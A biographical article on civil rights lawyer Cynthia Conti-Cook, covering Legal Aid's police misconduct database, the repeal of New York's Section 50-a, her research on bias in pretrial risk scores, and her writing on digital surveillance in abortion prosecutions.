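# Cynthia Conti-Cook: legal career, technology fellowships and main publications

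## Law school, civil rights practice and the Legal Aid police misconduct database (2006 to 2020)

Cynthia Conti-Cook is an American civil rights lawyer who studies how governments buy and use digital technology. She works on research and policy at the Surveillance Resistance Lab, a research and advocacy group. For roughly the first thirteen years of her career, she focused on police misconduct in New York. She sued officers, then helped run a database of their records when state law kept most such records secret.

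Conti-Cook graduated from the City University of New York School of Law in 2006 and joined Stoll, Glickman & Bellina, a small Brooklyn firm. According to Tashea's 2019 ABA Journal profile, *Cynthia Conti-Cook crunches the numbers to hold NYPD accountable for misconduct*, she brought more than 100 civil rights cases there against police and corrections officers. She began to see patterns of abuse that affected minority communities and cost the city millions of dollars. Tashea writes that Conti-Cook could have made a career of repeatedly suing the same officers, but she wanted to find the trends behind the cases and stop the abuse earlier.

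She spent seven years at the firm, so she probably moved to the Legal Aid Society in about 2013 or 2014. Legal Aid is a non-profit that provides New York City with public defenders and other free legal help. Conti-Cook was a staff attorney in its Special Litigation Unit, which brings law reform cases and supports the trial lawyers. Writers often call her a public defender, but this is only loosely accurate because defenders in the trial offices spend their days on arraignments, plea offers and hearings, with dozens of open cases each. Her speaker profile for the 2017 conference of NLADA, the national association of legal aid and defender offices, lists her duties as supervising the misconduct database, helping trial staff, and leading impact litigation (lawsuits meant to change a rule or practice for many people) on policing, data collection and the risk scores that she later studied as a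 fellow.

### The Cop Accountability Project

Many criminal cases in New York start from little more than an officer's account. WNYC's *When a Cop's Right to Privacy Undermines Our Right* (2015) reported that at arraignment, the first court appearance, the lawyers and the judge discuss the accused person's past arrests, job and family ties, but rarely the officer's history. Defendants have a constitutional claim to some of that history. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to hand over evidence that could help to clear the accused, and later cases extended the duty to material that damages the credibility of a witness, including a police officer. But prosecutors could wait until the officer was about to testify, and by then many defendants had already pleaded guilty. The defence could not get the officer's file from the police either, because Section 50-a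 of the state's Civil Rights Law made it confidential.

Legal Aid's lawyers at first kept an informal, handwritten list of officers they knew had a history of misconduct. The Intercept's *Open Data Projects Are Fueling the Fight Against Police Misconduct* describes how the list grew into a spreadsheet and then a relational database, which lawyers could search from a phone app by 2016. A relational database links a table of officers to tables of lawsuits, court decisions and news stories, so a lawyer can enter an officer's name and find all the linked records. In the ABA Journal's *Databases create access to police misconduct cases*, a former official of the national defenders' association said defender offices had been trying to track police misconduct for decades, but she called the New York version a great advance.

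Legal Aid's database, called the Cop Accountability Project, drew on state and federal lawsuits, rulings in criminal cases, news reports, social media, lawyers' notes and disciplinary records that had come out in court. In October 2015 it listed about 7,000 of the roughly 35,000 officers in the New York Police Department (NYPD), and a year later it listed nearly 9,000. Tashea reports that by 2019 it held information on every NYPD officer, including 10,000 with records of alleged or proven misconduct.

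Speed matters most at a bail hearing, which may last only a few minutes. The defender looks up the officers named in the complaint and tells the judge what the database has on them. If an officer has a record of unlawful searches, the defender can argue that this search was probably unlawful too and that a court will later suppress the evidence. The defender can then argue for releasing the accused because the case is weaker than it looks.

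Samantha Seda, a Legal Aid lawyer in Queens, described one such hearing to The Intercept. Her client was 16, had no criminal history, and had spent more than a month in jail on $100,000 bail, accused of firing a shot into the air. She found that all three officers in the case had been sued. One had been acquitted in a drug-planting scandal, and his name had come up in at least nine misconduct cases. The judge dropped the bail and released the boy until trial. Seda cautioned that the accusations did not establish the officers' guilt. WNYC followed another attempt in June 2015, when the Legal Aid lawyer Renate Lunn recited the lawsuits against an arresting officer in Brooklyn, but the judge still set bail. These two hearings don't show how often the tactic works.

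The database also missed a good deal of misconduct. WNYC found a Bronx officer who had pleaded guilty in 2012 to internal charges that included making false accusations against colleagues and misleading investigators. Legal Aid later represented 48 people he arrested after that guilty plea, but its lawyers never knew about it. Every case ended in a dismissal or the defendant's plea before the officer had to testify. His record existed only in police files, so a search of public lawsuits would not have found it.

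The pooled records could show where lawsuits clustered. Using Legal Aid's figures, The Intercept reported that people sued NYPD officers in federal court 966 times between June 2015 and May 2016, and that at least 47 of those suits concerned one precinct, the 75th in East New York, Brooklyn. Black plaintiffs brought 82 percent of the suits and white plaintiffs 2 percent. Nearly half of the suits alleged excessive force. These figures count accusations and depend partly on who manages to find a lawyer, but nobody could use the complaint statistics the city published at the time to connect an allegation to an officer or incident.

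Tina Luongo, who led Legal Aid's criminal defence practice, told Tashea that the database had led to a lawsuit over racial bias in how police applied loitering laws to transgender sex workers of colour, and that the NYPD changed its procedures and practice as a result. A single arrest seldom proves such bias, because an officer can nearly always give a reason for it, so a claim like this needs evidence from many arrests.

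In 2019 the project made part of its database public through CAPstat, a website where visitors could look up an officer by name. It held federal civil rights suits against the NYPD from 2015 to June 2018 and several years of disciplinary records leaked to BuzzFeed News. Undark's *In Response to Police Misconduct, a Flourishing of Online Databases* dates the release to March 2019, while Legal Aid describes a pilot in 2018. The rest of the database stayed private because it included confidential sources and material protected by attorney-client privilege. To build the public part, Legal Aid's interns spent several years reading the federal courts' online records and copying out the details by hand. The site showed that in the three years after 2014 people had sued dozens of officers over chokeholds, which the NYPD had banned in 1993.

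Accounts differ on who created the database and CAPstat. Conti-Cook's faculty page at Lawline, which sells courses to lawyers, credits her with "co-creation" of both. The Intercept calls her one of the database's curators. Her 2019 NYU Bernstein Conference profile describes her as supervising the database and having "helped launch" it. These descriptions are consistent if she was the supervising lawyer on a shared project. Julie Ciccolini, her colleague at Legal Aid, has a strong claim to having designed the database, and trial lawyers kept the first list before either of them was involved. Conti-Cook told Undark that CAPstat was modeled on Chicago's Citizens Police Data Project, which the journalist Jamie Kalven's Invisible Institute launched in 2015. CAPstat's launch text, preserved by the Community Resource Hub, credits decades of work by grassroots movements, journalists, civil rights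 lawyers and academics.

### "Defending the Public" and "Open Data Policing"

Conti-Cook explained the reasoning behind the project in two law review articles. The earlier one, *Defending the Public* (2016), appeared in the Seton Hall Law Review and is about judges. The National Association for Public Defense published a short version of the argument, drawn from her research, on its site as *Defending Democracy*.

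It begins with the writs of assistance, the open-ended warrants that let British customs agents search colonial merchants' premises. Anger at those searches led to the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable search and seizure. In the twentieth century the courts enforced it through the exclusionary rule, under which judges throw out evidence that police obtained unlawfully. In Terry v. Ohio (1968) the Supreme Court described scrutiny of police encounters as a traditional responsibility of the judiciary. So the courts can already review police conduct case by case, independently of the police department. Yet reformers after 2014 focused on training, body cameras and special prosecutors, all of which belong to the executive branch, like the police.

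She argues that judges barely use the power they have. Only 2 percent of arrests nationwide end in dismissal because of suppressed evidence. Judges could also let jurors consider an officer's professional record when deciding whether to believe the officer, but defence lawyers often cannot see that record. Without it, court review becomes a formality. The 2 percent figure is the weakest part of her argument, though her point about hidden records doesn't depend on it. The rate would also be low if most searches were lawful, and many cases end in pleas before anyone contests the search.

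Conti-Cook's *Open Data Policing*, published by the Georgetown Law Journal Online in 2017, responds to an essay by the law professor Jocelyn Simonson on the right to film the police. Simonson had observed that police departments control body camera footage from the moment of recording to the decision to release it. Conti-Cook extends the point to what she calls "police accountability data", meaning any information about police misconduct, whether it comes from a camera, an internal complaint or a lawsuit. She argues that whoever holds the data controls the story of what happened.

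Much of the article surveys state law. Police chiefs and politicians had promoted body cameras as a means of transparency, but in 2015 twelve states passed laws that mostly restricted public access to the footage and other police records, and nineteen more considered such laws. Legislators usually cited the privacy of the people on film. Conti-Cook replies that most public records laws already had privacy exemptions that would cover, for example, a recording from inside someone's home, so exempting all footage protects the police and adds little for anyone else. Seattle had managed to post blurred videos on YouTube, while the NYPD quoted the news channel NY1 a price of $36,000 for five weeks of footage. She also cites an analysis of leaked police union contracts, more than a third of which allowed or required the destruction of complaint and disciplinary records after a set time.

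Until legislatures change course, she proposes that people outside government create their own data. Residents film arrests, public defenders collect lawsuits, and programmers turn traffic-stop records into searchable sites. She argues that Legal Aid's database changed who gets to define misconduct by counting lawsuits and court rulings alongside official complaints. As evidence, she notes that the NYPD had begun to include allegations from lawsuits when assessing the risk an officer posed. The NYPD's lawyer described a new system for tracking officers' credibility problems as an attempt to do accurately what Legal Aid was doing badly.

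Her main example, a comparison of two police killings, is less convincing. In Chicago, the public learned that Jason Van Dyke, the officer who shot the teenager Laquan McDonald, had faced 17 earlier accusations without being penalized. Prosecutors obtained a murder indictment and the police superintendent lost his job. In New York, the public knew nothing of the record of Daniel Pantaleo, the officer whose chokehold killed Eric Garner on Staten Island in July 2014, and a grand jury declined to indict him. Conti-Cook attributes much of the difference in outcome to the difference in disclosure. But the cases also involved different kinds of force and different prosecutors in different states, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of disclosing an officer's complaint history. She concludes, more modestly, that the most accurate account of policing lies somewhere between the official version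 and what the public reports, and that readers need access to both.

Conti-Cook wrote, in a passage that The Intercept quotes, that Legal Aid's work would not replace legislative reform "no matter how large its database grows".

### Section 50-a and the campaign against it

The reform she had in mind was the repeal of Section 50-a. Under New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), government records are presumed open unless another statute makes them confidential. Section 50-a, which the legislature passed in 1976, made confidential all police "personnel records used to evaluate performance toward continued employment or promotion" unless the officer consented or a court ordered disclosure. Judges interpreted this to include disciplinary records, even for off-duty misconduct.

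City agencies then became stricter about releasing officers' records. The Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), which investigates complaints from the public, had answered some requests for these records until October 2014, when its executive director lost his job amid accusations that he had released protected material. After that it refused all requests. The New York City Bar Association (2023) notes that journalists could also see information about disciplinary cases until 2016, when the NYPD ended this access, citing Section 50-a. The department took down a clipboard of disciplinary summaries that had hung in its press office.

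In a case that bears Luongo's name, Legal Aid sued the CCRB for a summary of any substantiated complaints against Pantaleo. A trial judge ruled in Legal Aid's favour in 2015, and the board appealed. The legal scholar Levine (2017) recounts in *We Need to Talk About Police Disciplinary Records* that Legal Aid's lawyers still did not have the record in March 2017, when a CCRB employee leaked it to the press.

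Conti-Cook also called publicly for full repeal, in an opinion piece she wrote with Dan Quart, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, for the political magazine City & State. The Chief, a newspaper for city workers, reported that in the piece they criticised a court ruling on Section 50-a for giving "little weight to the public interest". In October 2019 the New York State Senate held a hearing on a repeal bill and listed her among the witnesses as a Legal Aid staff attorney. She moved to a technology fellowship at the Ford Foundation around that time, so she had probably left Legal Aid before the legislature voted.

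Legislators repealed Section 50-a in June 2020, within weeks of George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer with a long disciplinary history. The repeal took effect immediately, and legislators also added to FOIL a definition of police disciplinary records that included complaints. Floyd's death and the protests after it explain the timing, but the campaign was years old. In *Time's Up for Secrecy in NY Police Departments*, written for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), Taguine and Hodgson credit advocates and families whose relatives the police had killed. Valerie Bell, whose son Sean died when police fired 50 bullets on the morning of his wedding, told the senators that the law repeatedly shielded abusive officers (Bell, 2019). Communities United for Police Reform, a New York coalition, brought many of these groups together. Conti-Cook was one of many people who wrote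 and testified.

### The objections, and how open the records are now

The police contested the database from its early days. Lawrence Byrne, then the NYPD's deputy commissioner for legal matters, told WNYC in 2015 that it was full of inaccurate and misleading information from unfounded allegations in lawsuits. The objection has some merit, because a lawsuit gives the plaintiff's version of events, and the city may settle to avoid the cost of a trial, with no admission or finding about whether the allegations are true. Kalven, who runs the Chicago database, agrees that a complaint alone does not show that an officer is bad.

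The usual reply is that official findings are also a poor guide. Undark reported that many review boards close a large share of complaints without a clear conclusion, and that in about half of New York's misconduct cases over several years, the NYPD ignored the CCRB's recommendation or imposed less discipline than it recommended. Rachel Moran, a law professor, argues that the public cannot judge whether such a system works unless it sees every allegation. Her argument is a persuasive reason to study the system, but a weaker reason to think ill of an officer with one unproven complaint. Conti-Cook acknowledged to Undark that there was room for debate about which complaints to publish.

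Patrick Lynch, president of the Police Benevolent Association, the largest police union, said that anyone with a grudge could use the allegations on CAPstat as inspiration for harassment or worse. He also said the site's purpose was to help guilty people beat their charges. However, disciplinary records were already generally public in twelve states in 2015, and New York's repeal law requires agencies to black out officers' home addresses, mobile numbers and medical histories.

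Scholars also disagree about officers' privacy. Levine would give misconduct records to the defence in a criminal case but not to the general public, because publication could unfairly ruin a reputation. This would have met most of Seda and Lunn's needs at a bail hearing, but it would not have helped a neighbourhood group or a reporter. Moran answers that courts have generally limited the right to privacy to intimate, highly personal or political matters, which do not include allegations about an officer's work in uniform. Conti-Cook argues that secrecy harms bereaved families, trust in the courts and democratic decisions about policing, and she judges those harms greater than any an officer suffers from disclosure.

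After the repeal, unions sued to stop publication and mostly lost. The CCRB soon released thousands of complaint records going back to 2000, including unsubstantiated ones, according to Monestime (2023), in *The [De]Value of Unsubstantiated Allegations Against the Police*. Many police departments still withheld any complaint they had not upheld. Taguine and Hodgson write that these departments withheld virtually everything because they rarely upheld complaints.

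New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, settled both of the main questions on 20 February 2025. One case began when the New York Post filed 144 requests for disciplinary records and the NYPD in effect refused all but one. The police union's lawyer told the judges that applying the repeal to older files would eliminate more than four decades of statutory rights, according to the transcript of *Matter of NYP Holdings v. New York Police Department* (2025). The court unanimously disagreed. Judge Halligan (2025), in *Matter of NYP Holdings, Inc. v. New York City Police Department*, reasoned that FOIL applies to any record an agency holds, regardless of its age, and that the legislature could have exempted older records in 2020 but had not.

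The other case concerned complaints that investigators had not substantiated. Judge Cannataro (2025), in *Matter of New York Civ. Liberties Union v. City of Rochester*, held that officers keep FOIL's ordinary privacy protection but that a department cannot use it to withhold all such records. The department must review each record, give a specific reason for anything it withholds, and release the rest with redactions where it reasonably can. The records are therefore open in principle but still slow to obtain, because a department can dispute each one.

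In New York City much of the material is now online. Legal Aid replaced CAPstat in 2022 with Law Enforcement Look Up, which adds prosecutors' records of officers whose credibility judges have doubted, payroll data and more than 1,000 news articles, according to the Legal Aid Society (2022). The site does not merge these into a single profile for each officer because, Legal Aid explains, names, badge numbers and precincts change, and many sources lack the one stable identifier, a tax number. Users must therefore check for themselves that a record belongs to the right person, which partly concedes Byrne's old complaint about accuracy.

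Conti-Cook's *Digging Out From Under Section 50-a* (2022) found that access to disciplinary records had helped community groups, journalists and lawyers understand the extent of misconduct, but whether it has changed police behaviour is more doubtful. *This Is What Transparency Looks Like* (Nahra, 2025) compared the trend in misconduct before and after the repeal in June 2020 and found no reduction. The pandemic and mass protests make that comparison less reliable because they changed how often police and public met, but the result does not support the hope that disclosure alone would deter officers. By October 2026, the city had paid out nearly $1 billion for police misconduct since 2018, when it began disclosing payouts, according to *NYPD misconduct payouts approach $1 billion* (Lau, 2026). That month Mayor Zohran Mamdani ordered the NYPD to review its use of force and be more transparent.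 His package of measures is also meant to add staff to the department's oversight agency and make it harder for officers to escape misconduct charges, according to *Mamdani orders NYPD to review use-of-force practices, increase transparency* (Donaldson, 2026).

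## Pretrial risk scores and the Data & Society fellowship (2018 to 2019)

In September 2018 Conti-Cook began a one-year fellowship at Data & Society, an independent non-profit research institute in Manhattan that studies the social effects of data and automation. She kept her post at Legal Aid. Data & Society announced seven fellows in this class, its fifth, including an artist, a labour organiser and an accessibility advocate. Each worked on an individual project and contributed to the institute's research.

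Her project mostly continued her Legal Aid work. In a closing talk in June 2019, which the institute released as *Exposing Police Misconduct Data in the Era of Digital Privacy Concerns*, she said most of her research that year had been on police misconduct data. The rest covered risk scores, surveillance technology and the procurement of private technology for policing and prosecutions.

She argued in the talk that American police already had a "right to be forgotten". The European Court of Justice had recognized such a right in 2014, but many American commentators said the First Amendment would never allow one in the United States. Conti-Cook replied that police unions had won something stronger in the 1970s, because laws like Section 50-a kept misconduct records from reaching newspapers at all. Eric Garner's sealed arrest history, by contrast, spread across the internet within a day of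 his death. By the time of the talk, Legal Aid had lost its suit for Pantaleo's record on appeal. People with fewer resources than the police, she said, would struggle to escape "the risk scores, gang database entries, and rap sheets" that follow them.

*Layers of Bias*, Conti-Cook's main publication on risk scores, appeared online in *Criminal Justice and Behavior* on 23 November 2018. The fellowship probably contributed little to the paper, since it had begun less than three months earlier and journal articles usually take longer than that to write and review. Her co-authors were the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse, her Legal Aid colleague Julie Ciccolini, and Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose advisory board Conti-Cook later joined.

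### The dispute over COMPAS

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring tool that estimates how likely an accused or convicted person is to miss court or be arrested again. *Beyond The Algorithm* (Center for Court Innovation, 2019) describes the usual design, in which a formula weights facts such as criminal history and age, adds them up, and sorts people into categories from low to high risk. Many courts adopted these tools to rely less on cash bail. About two-thirds of the people in local jails in 2016 were awaiting trial, often because they could not pay bail.

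In *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues argued that a widely used tool called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled 45 percent of Black people and 23 percent of white people high risk, figures that Eckhouse and colleagues discuss. Defenders of COMPAS answered that a high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for either race, which can be true even when the tool has this disparity.

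### The three layers

Eckhouse and colleagues sort the objections to risk scores into three layers. The top layer concerns fairness within the model, the middle layer concerns bias in the data, and the bottom layer concerns whether courts may judge individuals by group statistics at all.

The COMPAS dispute belongs to the top layer, and a hypothetical example shows the conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and that 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B will reoffend. In each group, a tool labels 60 percent of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60 percent of the people it labels high-risk will reoffend.

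| Illustration | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get one. The gap follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *v* the share of high-risk labels that are right, then:

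false positive rate = *c* × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*]

When *c* and *v* are equal across groups, only *p* can make their error rates differ. Someone could force the two rates to match, but to bring group A's rate down to 10 percent while keeping its labels 60 percent accurate, the tool could catch only 15 percent of group A's reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this conflict. Unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the tool predicts perfectly, a score cannot match the same chance of reoffending in every group and also give reoffenders the same average score across groups, and non-reoffenders likewise. Berk and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, conclude that the people with a stake in the system, not statisticians, should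 choose among the trade-offs. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that courts should treat equally risky people equally and that forcing error rates to match can make matters worse. That is a good answer to ProPublica if the risk estimates are accurate, but the paper concedes that models trained on arrests or convictions can systematically overstate the risk for minorities.

The problem in the middle layer is that courts have records only of the reoffenders whom police caught. Suppose 300 people in each group of 1,000 reoffend, but police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in group A and 30 percent in group B. The records then show 180 reoffenders in group A and 90 in group B. A tool trained on these records will rate group A as twice as dangerous, and anyone who tests it against the same records will find it accurate.

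The error rates of the top layer also become unreliable. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 300 people in each group who do reoffend. An auditor using arrest records would still count 120 false alarms among 820 supposed non-reoffenders in group A (15 percent) and 210 among 910 in group B (23 percent), so the tool would appear biased against group B, which police watch less.

Real gaps in arrest rates may be smaller than this, and they probably vary by offence, since police have more discretion over drug possession than over homicide. Small gaps still matter, because even slight biases in how arrests reflect offending could be enough to cast doubt on a finding about fairness, as Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) found using two real criminal justice datasets in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. The campaign site Mapping Pretrial Injustice quotes *Layers of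 Bias*, which calls biased data "a serious threat to the entire endeavor of data-driven risk assessment".

The most basic problem would remain even if the data were perfect. A tool compares a defendant with the pooled records of people "like" them, as *Precision justice* puts it, and reports what those people did. On New York City's current tool, 62 of every 100 released people who scored between 12 and 15 points returned for every court date, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026). A judge who jailed 100 people in that range would jail about 62 who would have returned for every date to hold about 38 who would have missed at least one, and the score does not distinguish between them.

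This objection also applies to judges' own predictions. A judge who distrusts a defendant because of two old warrants is reasoning from what other people with old warrants have done. If it is wrong to detain someone because of a group's record, the objection applies to predictive detention in general, with or without a formula.

Eckhouse and colleagues say that each layer depends on those below it, and that without assurances about the foundations "the fairness of the top layers is irrelevant". The top layer depends on the middle one for evidence, because an error rate computed from distorted records does not measure the error that matters. Both depend on the bottom layer for justification, since even accurate and balanced scores would not help if courts had no right to use them. But "irrelevant" is too strong, because a court that will use some tool regardless still has reason to pick the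 one with fewer known errors. Analysts can also at least estimate how much bias in the arrest data would overturn a result.

### Scores compared with judges

In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted these tools, called for their abolition. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, replied that judges would still estimate risk without them. A judge often has a few minutes to review the same arrest history the formula uses, so any bias in the records affects both, and the judge adds more bias. A tool's weights can at least be published and corrected.

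The three accept the point about data and cite *Layers of Bias* for it. They propose testing tools against convictions, filed charges and self-reported offending as well as arrests. Only self-reports really avoid the problem, because charges and convictions nearly always begin with an arrest.

The evidence that formulas predict better than people is fairly good. An earlier experiment had found laypeople as accurate as an algorithm at predicting reoffending. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung et al., 2020) reproduced that result, but the algorithms were more accurate in three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants got no immediate feedback on their guesses, which is closer to a judge's position. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2017) simulated bail decisions and found that ranking defendants by predicted risk lowered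 crime while jailing the same share of people. That result depends on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and on the assumption that judges would follow the ranking. The simulation also measured success from official records, so it cannot show whether those records are fair.

Psychologists who study the tools offer the most useful reply by separating predictive bias from disparate impact. A tool has predictive bias if the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups. It has a disparate impact if its use leads to harsher treatment of one group than before. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviewed 21 articles on 13 tools. Ten found that adopting a tool neither created nor worsened disparities, eight found that disparities shrank, and three found a disparate impact, though only one of those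 three was a strong study.

Tests of predictive bias usually treat rearrest as the true outcome, so the objection about data applies to them. Studies of impact mostly avoid it because they compare how many people of each race courts jailed before and after a tool arrived, and courts know whom they jailed. But Lawson and colleagues found few studies with that design, and most of the research covers only the pretrial stage. A finding of "no worse than before" also uses the old disparity as its baseline. The legal scholar Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, accepts that the tools tend to have unequal racial effects but considers rejecting them superficial or even counterproductive. She argues that the problem is prediction itself, which carries past inequality forward no matter who makes the prediction.

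The effect of a risk score depends heavily on how judges use it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about fictional defendants, some with a risk estimate. The estimate cut the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. Judges may behave differently in real cases, but the result shows how a tool could pass every statistical test and still widen disparities.

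### Pretrial scoring in 2025 and 2026

Pretrial risk assessment tools are still in use despite the criticism. A 2026 presentation to Hawaii legislators, *2026 Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties*, counts 23 states besides Hawaii that use them. One of the best-known tools is the Public Safety Assessment, which its developers built from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. According to the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, the tool estimates the chance of new criminal activity as well as of a missed court date. The concern about arrest data therefore applies directly to it. California's courts now publish validation studies of four tools, with recommendations for reducing bias, on the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page.

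Bail policy has meanwhile moved towards detention. *States Rapidly Advancing Wide-Ranging Bail Reform* (2026), published by ALEC, a group of state legislators that supports the trend, describes an Oklahoma bill that would require validated risk assessment tools and make courts document any departure from them. West Virginia instead barred release on a personal promise in felony cases, so a low score there can at best reduce the amount a defendant has to pay.

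New York's tool has a narrower purpose, because state law doesn't let judges set bail or detain people over a perceived danger to the public. The Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit that interviews people before arraignment, scores only the likelihood that they will return to court. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for past warrants, recent convictions, pending cases, unstable housing and the lack of a phone. A person with a clean record but no address or phone scores 17, while someone with a settled home and one felony conviction from five years ago scores 24. If both face a violent felony charge, the agency recommends release without conditions only for the person with the conviction.

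The recommendation also depends on the line between "low" and "high" risk, which HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* stresses is a policy decision. In New York, for example, people released on violent felony charges are statistically more likely than others to return to court, yet the agency requires a higher score before it recommends releasing them.

The tool works by the usual measures. In a 2025 revalidation by agency researchers Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 90 percent of the people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released attended every court date. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance, meaning without bail or supervision, for 87 percent of Black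 people, 88 percent of Hispanic people and 85 percent of white people. In violent felony cases with that recommendation, judges granted it to 43 percent of white people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and 26 percent of Black people.

After Goh and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, housing and other factors, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 percentage points to 9. They conclude that judges give too much weight to old warrants and unstable housing, which the score already includes. Their data lacked the specific charge in each case, so some of the remaining gap may reflect differences between cases. The figures are still good evidence that judges produce disparities of their own, but weaker evidence that a score corrects them, because nobody knows how often the judges looked at the score.

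Goh and colleagues also suggest why this tool avoids the pattern that ProPublica found in COMPAS. The tools that other researchers have shown to disadvantage Black and Hispanic people all predict rearrest, while New York's predicts court attendance. Courts record attendance themselves, so differences in policing distort those records less, although convictions and pending cases still enter the score. That advantage may not last if New York adopts new instruments. A bill in the State Assembly, the *Pretrial risk overview for threat evaluation, custody, and treatment (PROTECT) act* (2025), would create one to evaluate the threat that some defendants pose, and another bill in the same session would have courts approve one that covers "danger to the community". Either instrument would almost certainly have to be based on arrest or conviction records.

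## Technology fellow at the Ford Foundation (about 2019 to 2023)

The Ford Foundation is a large private foundation in New York that gives grants to non-profits. Its technology fellows advise the programme officers who choose the grants. One fellow said in an interview on the foundation's site that the job could mean helping colleagues evaluate new projects or helping grantees with problems such as collaborating securely. Conti-Cook was a technology fellow on the Gender, Racial, and Ethnic Justice team. According to her profile at the Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith organisation, she helped grantees respond to the surveillance of immigrants and to the possible use of technology against people who seek abortions or help others get them. She also advised Ford's mass incarceration team on police accountability and on bias in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, subjects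 she already knew from Legal Aid.

Conti-Cook probably started around October 2019. In April 2023 she told Inside Philanthropy, for the article *Is "Tech for Good" Actually Good?*, that she and her team had been doing this kind of analysis for "the past three and a half years". She was still a fellow then but spoke of wanting to leave something behind, so she probably left later that year.

### "Surveilling the Digital Abortion Diary"

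Her main publication from the fellowship is *Surveilling the Digital Abortion Diary*, an article in the University of Baltimore Law Review. It came out in October 2020, twenty months before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade and ended the federal right to abortion.

The article opens with Latice Fisher, a Black woman who arrived by ambulance at a hospital in Starkville, Mississippi, in 2017 with her stillborn fetus. Police obtained her statements to nurses, her medical records and the autopsy. None of this showed the intent to kill that a murder charge required, so the prosecutor told the grand jury that her phone proved it, because she had searched for ways to induce a miscarriage and had apparently bought misoprostol, an abortion drug, online. The jurors indicted her for second-degree murder. She went to jail in 2018, and prosecutors dropped the charges two years later, according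 to the online magazine Jezebel.

Conti-Cook argues that the case is typical. Prosecutions over the end of a pregnancy usually rest on circumstantial medical evidence and on what patients tell hospital staff. Direct evidence of intent is rare unless the woman confesses or keeps a diary, and without it a grand jury may refuse to indict. The data on a phone can provide the same kind of evidence as a diary. Conti-Cook later told Fortune (2022) that such data gives police "the mental chatter inside our heads".

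Truthout's *Pregnant People May Be Under Intensified Tech Surveillance in Post-"Roe" US* quotes Conti-Cook as writing that "digital evidence fills a gap for prosecutors" when medical theories cannot explain why a pregnancy ended. A search for abortion pills shows at most that someone considered taking them, but a jury that has read the searches may stop asking for proof that she took them or that they caused the loss.

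Besides searches, the article covers period-tracking apps, wearable devices, internet-connected home devices, purchases, social media and the routine records of government agencies, all of which leave evidence that police can collect. Unlike a patient's conversation with a doctor, which has some legal protection, a question typed into a search engine has almost none. When states close clinics, more people look for information online, which creates more evidence. As Gramling (2024) notes, Conti-Cook cites a Guttmacher Institute finding that many young American women turn to Google for information on ending a pregnancy themselves.

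She predicted that if Roe fell, states would make abortion a crime again and prosecutions would increase. Technology could then "exponentially accelerate" the legal danger to pregnant people, their providers and anyone who helped them. She expected the same methods to be used against women who never wanted an abortion. In *Should Women Delete Their Period Tracker Apps in the Wake of Dobbs?*, Wolfe (2022) quotes her warning that the state could monitor and punish decisions to take medication, drink alcohol or smoke during pregnancy.

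### How police obtain the data

The easiest way for police to search a phone is to ask the owner's permission. Since Riley v. California (2014), they have generally needed a warrant to search a phone taken during an arrest, unless the owner agrees. Conti-Cook told Jezebel that in criminal cases police had usually obtained the data with a search warrant or because people handed over their phones "voluntarily", thinking they had no right to refuse. Officers can then connect the phone to a forensic tool that copies everything on it, including emails, texts, photos, locations and app data. The technology policy group Upturn (2020) reported that police across the country search thousands of phones this way every day.

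Police can also demand a suspect's messages or search history from the companies, or they can use a reverse warrant, which starts without a suspect. A geofence warrant covers every phone that was near a place at a certain time, such as an abortion clinic on a Tuesday morning. A keyword warrant covers everyone who searched for a term. Truthout reported that Google responded to more than 10,000 geofence warrants in 2020, though these were for all kinds of crime. Some location data is for sale, so police may not need a warrant to get it.

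In May 2022, after a draft of the Supreme Court's decision leaked, Conti-Cook and Kate Bertash published *The end of Roe means we'll be criminalized* in the Los Angeles Times. Bertash worked at the Digital Defense Fund, which provides security help to abortion groups. They advised readers to refuse consent to phone searches, use encrypted messages that disappear, and choose browsers and search engines that keep less data. The advice is mostly sound, but they wrongly grouped WhatsApp with less secure services, although it has encrypted messages end to end by default since 2016. They also wrote that no precaution could replace legal limits on what companies collect and what police can obtain.

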